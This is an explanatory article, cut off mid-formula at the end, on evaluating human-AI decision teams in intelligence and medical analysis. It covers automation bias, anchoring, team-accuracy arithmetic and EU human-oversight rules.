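# Testing human-machine teams: anchoring, overload, false confidence and skill loss in AI-assisted analysis

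## Analysts, decision aids and what a team test measures

An analyst turns incomplete information into a judgement for someone else to act on. An AI decision aid is software that ranks, summarises, labels or recommends while a person makes the final judgement. Hospitals use these aids to read scans, and companies use them to sort job applicants. Intelligence services collect far more than their staff can read, so they want these aids too.

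Developers normally test the software by itself, against cases with known answers, and publish a score. But a minister or commander usually receives the analyst's judgement, which also depends on what the analyst read, how carefully, and whether they overruled the machine at the right moments. A team test therefore measures team performance, the accuracy of the final judgements people make while using the aid. It covers the whole workflow: the incoming material, the aid, the screen, the people, the time they have and the rules for review.

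In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them because they cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or look at its missiles themselves. An analyst who uses a decision aid also delegates part of the looking, in this case to software. The analyst then has much the same difficulty with the software that the policymaker has with the analyst, since checking everything would mean doing all the work again.

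### What the aids do

Analysts traditionally build their own searches, filter and read the results, and look for patterns using what they already know. The US National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) describes how machines might change this work. A recommender would learn from the analyst's searches and suggest items unasked. The software would also help form hypotheses, look for evidence for and against them, and draft the report once the analyst had picked a working hypothesis. The National Academies committee thought suitable systems might not exist yet.

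Agencies are now building much of this. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, described AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists data processing and translation among them. Ellis also said the CIA had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he expects the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

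By June 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery for the US government, was already routinely circulating products that no person had touched, according to its director, Frank Whitworth. Each came in a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the template also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only sent the product out. Whitworth wanted readers to know this so that they could ask further questions. He added that a human may still need to double-check products used for targeting or warning.

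In both speeches officials were describing their own programmes, partly in the future tense, and neither speech, as reported, included a measurement of how well analysts judge with the tools. In public health, some figures are available. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency has eight trained staff who watch the world's media for outbreaks, using a World Health Organization (WHO) system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, that collects and categorises articles by text mining. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 99,945 items on the desk's dashboard from June to October 2023, about 653 a day. The staff kept 2,844 as signals worth checking and judged 425 to be events that might threaten the country. These figures describe an older, simpler version of the system, because WHO has since added AI to it. WHO scheduled the launch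 of the second version for 13 October 2025, according to its *Launch of EIOS v.2 and the pandemic simulator prototype* (2025). More than 110 member states use the system, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*.

These uses differ in what happens when the software is wrong, and three researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, built a classification on that difference. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, sort AI functions by the step that their output feeds:

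- Automated analysis transforms or enriches data without human supervision, for example by transcribing, translating and summarising intercepts. An error here can leave the reader with a false picture of the world.
- Information prioritisation directs an analyst's attention to some items ahead of others. An error wastes reading time or leaves something important unread.
- Collection support steers the gathering of new intelligence, such as where a camera points next. An error wastes the sensor's time.
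- Evaluation support judges the quality of reports, or how well they match the agency's priorities. An error can mislead managers about which programmes to expand and whom to promote.

The CIA's plan to compare drafts with tradecraft standards looks like evaluation support, its triage is information prioritisation, and the imagery agency's untouched products are automated analysis. Ish and colleagues warn against treating the categories as definitive. They classify functions, so one product can fall under several categories. In their example, an imaginary assistant briefs an analyst on a shaky government. The briefing includes an estimate that similar situations led to a no-confidence vote 67% of the time (automated analysis), a pointer to new restricted reporting (prioritisation), and a notice that the analyst's own accuracy rating has dropped to 47% (evaluation support). A tester would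 have to test these functions separately, because the analyst can misuse the probability estimate in ways unrelated to missing the new report.

### Counting errors at a warning desk

In an invented example, a warning desk receives 1,000 reports in an eight-hour shift, and its analysts can read 200. Ten of the reports matter, meaning someone should act on them. The share of items that matter is the base rate, here 1%. A rate this low is realistic, since the events at the Korean desk came to about 0.4% of the articles. The true share there may be even lower, because about a quarter of the events came from other sources.

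Suppose the desk now gets an aid that flags some reports as important. Set against the truth, which the inventor of an example is allowed to know, its output over one shift looks like this:

| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives) | 92 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 898 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

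A false positive is a flag on a report that does not matter, and a false negative is a report that matters but gets no flag. Recall is the share of important reports that the aid flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are important, here 8 out of 100, or 8%. Neither measure can replace the other, because an aid that flagged all 1,000 reports would have perfect recall but would not help an analyst choose which ones to read.

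Accuracy, the share of all reports that the aid labels correctly, is the measure that most people would ask for first, and here it is close to worthless. This aid is right 906 times in 1,000, or 90.6%. A broken aid that never flags anything is right 990 times, or 99%. Ish and colleagues make the same point with a missile warning system: the base spends most of its time not under attack, so a system can score well merely by staying silent. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error as equally bad. For an analyst they are hardly comparable, since a false positive costs some minutes of reading, while Ish and colleagues find it hard to put any defensible price on a false negative. (They get round this by modelling how many useful items turn up for a given amount of reading time.)

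The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate. Suppose the same aid, with 80% recall and a tendency to flag about 9% of unimportant reports, were tested on 1,000 reports of which half were important. It would flag 400 important reports and about 46 others, for a precision of roughly 90%. A buyer who saw only that test would expect nine flags in ten to be correct, but with the same software in actual use, fewer than one in ten would be.

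A further problem is that nobody on a real desk fills in the bottom row of the table. The Korean staff set aside some 97,000 articles, and no one has gone back to check how many mattered. Their database held 15 of the 20 relevant events that WHO posted over the period. The desk had learnt of seven of those from WHO's own site and spotted the other eight an average of about 20 days before WHO listed them. It had not recorded the remaining five as events, which Kim and colleagues attribute to differing standards rather than oversight. Spotting eight events early is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence of recall, and Kim and colleagues list sensitivity (another word for recall) among the things still to be evaluated.

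### Person alone, aid alone, person with aid

A study of a decision aid can compare three conditions, or arms: people without the aid, the aid without people, and people with the aid. All three arms must use the same cases, and both groups of people must have the same amount of time. Many studies include only two of the arms. Researchers can't tell whether the aid helped if the person-alone arm is missing, or whether the person added anything to the aid if the aid-alone arm is missing.

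At the warning desk, if analysts without the aid picked their 200 reports at random, they would find two of the important ones on average. Real analysts choose by source and subject, so suppose they find five. If every flag went out as a warning, the aid alone would catch eight important reports and send 92 false warnings. With the aid, the analysts can read all 100 flagged reports and 100 others.

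Those figures don't determine how well the analysts and the aid will do together. The analysts read eleven or twelve useless flags for every real one, and they might well dismiss three real flags as more of the same. If they also find nothing among the extra hundred, the team ends up with five, which is no better than the analysts alone and worse than the aid. If they instead recognise all eight real flags and catch one of the two that the aid missed, the team finds nine out of ten. That is better than either the analysts or the aid alone, a result researchers call complementarity. The aid's test score would be the same in both cases.

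Whether the team did worse than the aid also depends on the measure. The team that found five might have forwarded only one false warning, which would give it a precision of 83% against the aid's 8%, and many commanders would prefer that team. Ish and colleagues describe the choice of measure as an implicit statement about which risks one would rather run, so testers should make that choice before they see the results.

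People and AI complement each other less often than the word "team" suggests. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews sixty years of work and concludes that people with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, while the combination tends to bring gains in creating content and formulating problems. This is a broad summary in a preprint, not evidence about any particular desk. The distinction matters for tools like the CIA's, which would help with both drafting and judging, because a trial that found better drafts would not be evidence of better judgements.

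### From control rooms to automation bias

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued that automating a plant may expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. She wrote that the usual design automates normal operation but leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The irony is that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

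In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied the problem in flight simulators and named it automation bias. They tested airline pilots, and later students on a simpler simulated flight task. In the student experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?*, one group monitored the instruments with a very reliable but imperfect aid, and another group worked without it. The group without the aid did better. Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing events it failed to announce, and errors of commission, following its wrong advice even where their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

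At the warning desk, an analyst makes an omission error by overlooking one of the two unflagged reports because no flag drew attention to it, and a commission error by sending out one of the 92 false flags as a genuine warning. Omission errors are harder to establish because the analyst might have overlooked the report anyway. Testers need the person-alone arm to measure how many such reports people find without flags. The analysts who threw out three good flags made neither error, but they relied on the aid too little. Reliance is how far people's final answers follow the aid, measured from what they do rather than what they say about it.

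Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They treated automation bias and complacency (checking a machine less than one should) as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Complacency occurs mostly when other tasks compete for the operator's time, as they do for most analysts. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instruction reliably removed them.

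The earlier research tested pilots and students rather than intelligence analysts, and later research has much the same gap. Few published experiments test working analysts, though some work at the National Intelligence University is a partial exception. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, recruitment, teaching and software. In 2019, the National Academies committee wrote that pairing analysts with machines would pose new kinds of challenges and require new research. Analysts' judgments can be harder to check than doctors', which matters a good deal when applying hospital results to intelligence work. A radiologist's reading can often be compared with a biopsy, whereas an intelligence warning may lead someone to act and so prevent the event that would have proved it right.

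## Why a model's test score does not settle whether its use is safe

Suppose a supplier offers the warning desk a new aid that scores 94% on a fair test, where the old one scored 90%. The desk's managers would like to conclude that the desk will now make fewer mistakes. A short argument shows why they can't:

1. A decision aid does harm through the final judgements that people make with it.
2. Those judgements depend on what people do when the aid is right and what they do when it is wrong.
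3. What people do varies with the workflow, the task and the people themselves.
4. So the aid's own score cannot tell the managers how accurate the desk's judgements will be.

A decision aid leaves the final judgement to a person, so it is nearly true by definition that the aid does harm only through what that person decides. One exception is that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sends some imagery products to readers without any analyst's judgement in between. Another is that an aid that raises too many flags wastes analysts' time whatever they decide.

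If the claim is right, it limits what a common kind of safety test can show. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team graded 888 answers that four chatbots gave to 222 questions from patients, and judged between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those rates are useful, but harm also depends on what patients do with the answers, because a patient can ignore an unsafe answer without harm or be seriously harmed by misreading a sound one.

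A model's test score is still useful. An aid that is usually wrong will help hardly anyone, and the score is the quickest way to identify one.

### The arithmetic of a team

Where each judgement is either right or wrong, the accuracy of a team splits into two parts:

team accuracy = P(aid right) × P(team right when aid right) + P(aid wrong) × P(team right when aid wrong)

P stands for probability. The formula holds for every team because the aid is either right or wrong on each case. A developer's test measures how often the aid is right, and therefore how often it is wrong. The other two quantities describe what people do, so the developer can't get them from the software.

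Suppose the old aid is right on 90 cases in 100. The analysts keep 98% of its right answers and correct half of its errors, so the team is right 93.2% of the time. The new aid is right on 94 cases in 100, and the analysts again keep 98% of the right answers. But its errors are harder to spot, and the analysts correct only 10% of them. The team is right 92.7% of the time, slightly less often than before.

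| Per 100 cases | 90% aid, half of errors caught | 94% aid, a tenth of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| Right answers overturned | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Errors corrected | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Errors left standing | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Team accuracy | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The fall from 50% to 10% is invented and steep. At 18% the two teams would tie. But some fall is plausible, because improving an aid probably removes its most obvious errors, which leaves the ones that are harder to see, and people may check less once they trust the aid.

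The table also shows that people improve on the aid only when they correct more errors than they introduce by overturning right answers. The first team gains 5.0 points from corrections and loses 1.8 by overturning right answers, so it beats its aid by 3.2 points. The second team ends up 1.3 points below its aid. Improving on the aid gets harder as aids get better, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. Once an aid is more than about 98% accurate, people who overturn 2% of its right answers can't beat it even if they catch every error.

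Like any measure of accuracy, the formula gives every error the same weight, so a warning desk would do better to apply it separately to the reports that matter.

Human-AI teams can perform very differently even when their AIs are equally accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

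The AI had the same test score in both tasks, but the teams finished 21 points apart. The formula implies that the bird-watchers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90%. It also implies that the people reading hotel reviews, who scored below the AI, must have overturned at least one in twenty of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and two tasks can't establish it.

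### Radiologists with an aid better than most of them

Hotel reviews are very different from professional work. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the results in July 2023 and revised them in August 2026.

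The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each disease from the image alone. The clinical history contained the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The history matters because a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no persistent cough.

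Radiologists differ a good deal in skill and charge a good deal for their time, so the researchers compared each radiologist with himself or herself as far as they could. They used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier answers.
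- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

Most chest diseases have no definitive test to check a diagnosis against, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to judge every case from the X-ray and the history, and averaged the probabilities they gave. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its prediction with the radiologist's own would have scored 0.88, so most radiologists could have gained from the AI.

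On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not bring them significantly closer to the specialist panel, and they took about 4% longer. They did use the predictions, since the distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. The clinical history, which the AI never had, brought them a modest 4% closer to the panel.

The average did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. Readings improved when the AI put the chance of disease close to zero, or when the radiologist was unsure. They got worse when the AI's prediction fell in the middle of the range, or when the radiologist was already confident that the patient did not have the disease. More evidence would not make radiologists worse, on average, if they weighed it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists revised their probabilities. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the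 AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where 1 is full weight, and gave their own 0.88. They also counted some evidence twice, by treating the AI's reading and their own as independent although both came from the same X-ray. In this model, the double counting explains why some readings got worse, because underweighting alone would only have reduced the AI's benefit.

Unfamiliarity with the AI is not an obvious explanation. Before starting, every radiologist learned how the AI had performed against other radiologists, saw its output on fifty example patients, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In the closing survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

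It is unclear how much of this applies to analysts. The experiment tested working professionals on realistic cases with a familiar kind of screen, which few studies do. But its classifier dated from 2019 and gave only a number, and there was no time limit. The specialist panel had seen the clinical history, which made the standard harder for the AI to meet. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI or for people who have had longer to learn how an aid tends to behave. The nearest match in intelligence work is something like RAND's example of a 67% estimate for a no-confidence vote. In that example, a specialist receives a probability from software that has processed many of the same reports, but the specialist also has information that the software lacks.

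### Averages over many experiments

One experiment with one classifier could be a fluke. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one side did better by half a standard deviation. The teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A buyer who saw only the comparison with people alone would count most of these aids as successes.

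The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this is mostly evidence about decision aids used in this usual arrangement.

Results were worse for choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) than for creative tasks such as writing or making images (g = 0.19). The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks is not, since it rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. The evidence for gains in creating content is thus weaker than Tong's broad summary suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect from showing people the AI's confidence or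 an explanation of its answer.

Nearly all of those experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, with an almost entirely new set of studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss is therefore hard to attribute to a defect of the older technology.

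The newer figure needs some caution because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual in other ways. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction of numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so errors in the data could make the true uncertainty wider than the interval.

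Results vary greatly in both analyses. I², a standard measure of disagreement between studies, was above 90% throughout, meaning that chance accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, so a desk should not expect to get the average result. Some of the variation seems to come from the workflow. In the newer set, teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the job. People also gained more over working alone where the AI gave explanations, which was not the case in the earlier analysis. But those studies also differed in their tasks, software and participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons can't establish causes. The claim that the workflow itself changes what people do is therefore the least secure step in the argument so far. A direct test would keep the aid, the cases and the kind of people the same and change only the procedure.

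### Members of the public with a chatbot

A radiologist's AI aid receives the X-ray without anyone having to describe it, but a chatbot depends on what its user types, which gives the user a second way to affect the result.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots, with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and participants imagined facing one. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

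When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, many participants left out symptoms that the model needed. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but participants did not include it in their final answer. Wording also affected the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

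This complicates the formula for team accuracy, because the aid no longer gets the same case from the user as it did in the developer's test. Its chance of being right can drop in use, before anyone has decided whether to believe it. The answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 language models on 19 mental health cases, presenting the same clinical information as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient, and found that the recommendations differed. Many models answered clinicians as a consulting colleague would and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. Developers who test only with clinicians' questions therefore don't see the answers patients will get.

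Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers sometimes have one language model play the user and another the assistant. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, almost twice the rate of real participants, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, also well above the real rate. The simulated results also did little to predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

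It would help if users could tell good answers from poor ones, but there is slight evidence that they can't. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated medical answers from several chatbots and gave all the chatbots similarly favourable marks. Ten raters are far too few to establish whether users in general can tell the difference.

Bean and colleagues tested laypeople on imaginary medical cases, using three models from 2024. The drop in performance would probably be smaller for analysts, who know their subject and ask questions as part of their job. But like the study's participants, an analyst asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar weapons programme may not know which details matter.

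### What European law expects of the overseer

Under the European Union's AI Act, people have to catch the errors of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and border control. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

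The requirement in Article 14 works only if someone who knows about automation bias can notice it in a particular case and resist it. The evidence that people can do this is poor. In the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, instruction did not reliably remove the bias. The power to override an aid helps only if the overseer recognises when to use it. Article 14 also mentions only the risk of relying on the AI too much. The radiologists in the Stanford X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, and a warning against trusting it too much might have led them to give it even less.

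The Act also gives no way to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open problem to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. The team formula suggests a partial answer. A regulator could interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence, and ask the provider how often overseers judge correctly when the system is wrong.

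Article 14 prescribes a procedure in one area, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. An inspector can confirm that both checks took place, although the requirement doesn't guarantee that either was done well.

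None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, partly because work on the technical standards was delayed. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not cover most intelligence desks, though it will cover some police and border analysts.

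### Better models, or no people

If people pass on every answer unchanged and the model is used on the same kinds of cases it was tested on, the team is exactly as accurate as the model. A developer could then accept all these findings and still be right that people are the weak part, and that a good enough model will make their behaviour irrelevant. But the agency would have no human safeguard, even if its procedures call for one.

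If analysts sometimes overrule a model, their decisions account for a growing share of the team's mistakes as the model improves. For example, if a model is right 99% of the time, and analysts keep 98% of its right answers and correct half of its errors, the team is right about 97.5% of the time. The team makes about two and a half times as many errors as the model would alone, and most of them occur when analysts overturn a right answer.

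A better chatbot might also close some of the gap that Bean and colleagues found, for instance by asking for symptoms the patient left out. A test with real users could measure that improvement. It could hardly show up in a test that gives the model the full scenario, because the models in the study already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases under those conditions.

The same arithmetic supports the more radical proposal of removing the person. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams did markedly worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that, on the measures these experiments used, it would have been better on average to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the radiology results, when the AI put the chance of disease close to zero, its predictions helped the radiologists, but the AI alone still did better than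 radiologists with its help.

Removing the person makes sense when the AI clearly outperforms people on the kinds of cases it will handle, the people have no useful information that the AI lacks, and someone can check the results often enough to notice when the AI starts to fail. Transcribing clear recordings in a common language might meet these conditions.

Those conditions did not hold for X-rays where the AI's prediction was uncertain. On these, radiologists working without the AI came closer to the specialist panel's assessments than the AI did. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that assigning some patients to the AI and the rest to radiologists would produce better decisions than assigning all of them to either one. The problem is then to decide which cases to automate.

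The conditions are even harder to meet for intelligence warnings. The events that matter are rare and the truth often stays unknown, so an agency would struggle to show that its software beats its analysts. An opponent who learns what the software looks for can also change his behaviour, and last year's test score then no longer applies. A human analyst can be fooled in the same way, but may at least hear from a colleague or a source that something has changed.

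When the imagery agency sends out a product made without an analyst, an officer or official still has to decide whether to believe it. That reader has to catch the software's errors, probably with less time than an analyst and less practice at reading satellite images. A test of the fully automated workflow would have to include these readers and measure what they do when the product is wrong.

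## Anchoring: when the machine's answer comes first

An analyst who sees an AI aid's estimate before reading the file may settle on a different figure from an analyst who reads the file first, although both end up with the same information. Anchoring occurs when a value seen first pulls a later judgement towards it more than the value justifies as evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number drew people's estimates towards it.

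Any movement towards an irrelevant anchor is a mistake. But an aid's estimate is usually relevant, so a sensible analyst should move towards it somewhat, though it is hard to say how far.

Doctors often use "anchoring" in another sense. In *Why we still miss breast cancers*, it means that a radiologist keeps to an initial diagnosis despite conflicting information. An analyst anchored on their own first answer in this way would move too little towards the aid's answer, whereas one anchored on the aid's number moves too far towards it. Both happen, so it helps to specify whose number is the anchor.

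### Is moving halfway a bias?

Suppose an analyst estimates that 30% of a hostile army's brigades are ready to deploy. An aid whose estimates are usually close puts the figure at 60%, and the analyst settles on 45%. Researchers measure such a shift by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

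In this example, the weight is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the aid, and a weight of 1 means the analyst adopted its figure.

Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how far off the analyst and the aid usually are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If neither consistently guesses too high or too low, one can calculate the weight that gives the smallest average squared error. The table shows this weight for invented errors, given in percentage points. "Partly shared" means the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, as might happen if the analyst and the aid rely on many of the same reports.

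| Analyst's typical error | Aid's typical error | Best weight if errors are unrelated | Best weight if errors are partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |

So a shift from 30% to 45% is too small if the aid is the better estimator, about right if the two are equally good, and too large if the analyst is better. Knowing that the aid is "usually close" isn't enough to tell which case applies, because the analyst may usually be closer. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational for well-intentioned, independent advice, but that rule works only if the aid and the analyst are about equally accurate.

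To judge how well an analyst uses the aid, a manager would need past cases with known answers and, for each case, the analyst's unaided estimate, the aid's estimate and the reports each had used. The manager would also need to know whether the analyst moved less towards the aid's estimate when it was wrong. An analyst who moves most of the way towards good estimates and hardly at all towards bad ones is using the aid well. One who always moves halfway may give the aid the same average weight without telling good advice from bad.

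Even when an analyst clearly gives the aid's answer too much weight, anchoring might not be the cause. An analyst who believes a supplier's exaggerated claims about the aid's accuracy will also give its answer too much weight, even if their reasoning is logical.

Analysts often aren't told how reliable an aid is on cases like the one at hand. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this situation with 377 US residents. In each of 160 rounds, participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw whether an AI judged the person more likely to be over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. One group was told how the AI had been trained and how accurate it was, and the other was told nothing about it.

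When people in either group were nearly sure of something, they changed their beliefs most if the AI contradicted it and barely at all if the AI confirmed it. The large changes appear to be errors under a standard model of belief revision, which predicts smaller changes near certainty. But Kovach and colleagues point out that when people don't know how the advice is produced, the correct revision depends on further assumptions about what they believe. The same applies to an analyst who has a new aid and no record of its accuracy.

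### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias, whether by omission or commission, occurs only when the aid makes an error. Anchoring depends on how far a judgement moves compared with how far it should have moved. An analyst may show both biases if an aid's wrong estimate moves them away from a correct one.

Anchoring and automation bias can also occur separately. An analyst who misses an attack because no alarm went off shows automation bias, but had no number to anchor on. An analyst can also move too far towards an estimate that happens to be right, which is anchoring without error. The anchor can even be a colleague's guess or a figure in last year's report, with no machine involved. Rosbach and colleagues mention researchers who treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias, which is reasonable where the number comes from a machine. Testers still need to measure the two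 separately, because a test that shows every participant a number can't reveal what people miss when the aid gives no alert.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give that evidence more weight. The belief may have come from the aid. For example, an analyst who has just seen "60% ready" may search for signs of readiness and pass over reports of broken vehicles.

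People who check an AI aid's answer may still be anchored by it. In one of two experiments reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers by a version of GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers deliberately chose participants without expert knowledge of the questions, and specialists might have known better where to look.

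To distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias, a tester can ask for an estimate immediately after the analyst sees the machine's number, then record which documents the analyst opens. A shift before any further reading can't come from selective reading.

### Where the weight of advice fails

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can produce extreme values when the two are close. For example, an analyst who starts at 58%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 64% has moved six points but gets a weight of 3.

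Researchers commonly drop such cases or limit every weight to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice can change the result. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a statistical model fitted to the forecasts gave a personal AI assistant a weight of 0.55. The weight-of-advice formula gave 0.41, after the researchers excluded gaps of less than five units and limited the weights to the range from 0 to 1.

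A weight above 1 can even be correct when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose that unrest of a certain kind leads to a coup 10% of the time. One set of reports raises an analyst's estimate to 30%, and a separate set raises the aid's estimate to 60%. If the two sets are independent evidence, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, puts the chance of a coup at about 85%. Each set gives its own reason for going above 10%, so together they justify going above both estimates. An analyst who combined the evidence correctly would have a weight of about 1.8, and a researcher who cuts off values at 1 would lose the evidence that the analyst had done so.

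The average weight can also mislead. If half the analysts ignore the aid and half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway to the aid's answer. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick gave this warning about human advisers, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats it for machines. Publishing the whole spread of weights avoids the problem. The formula also can't be used for advice without a number, such as the verdicts in the photograph experiment.

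Some researchers avoid the problem of extreme values by using a variant:

relative reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

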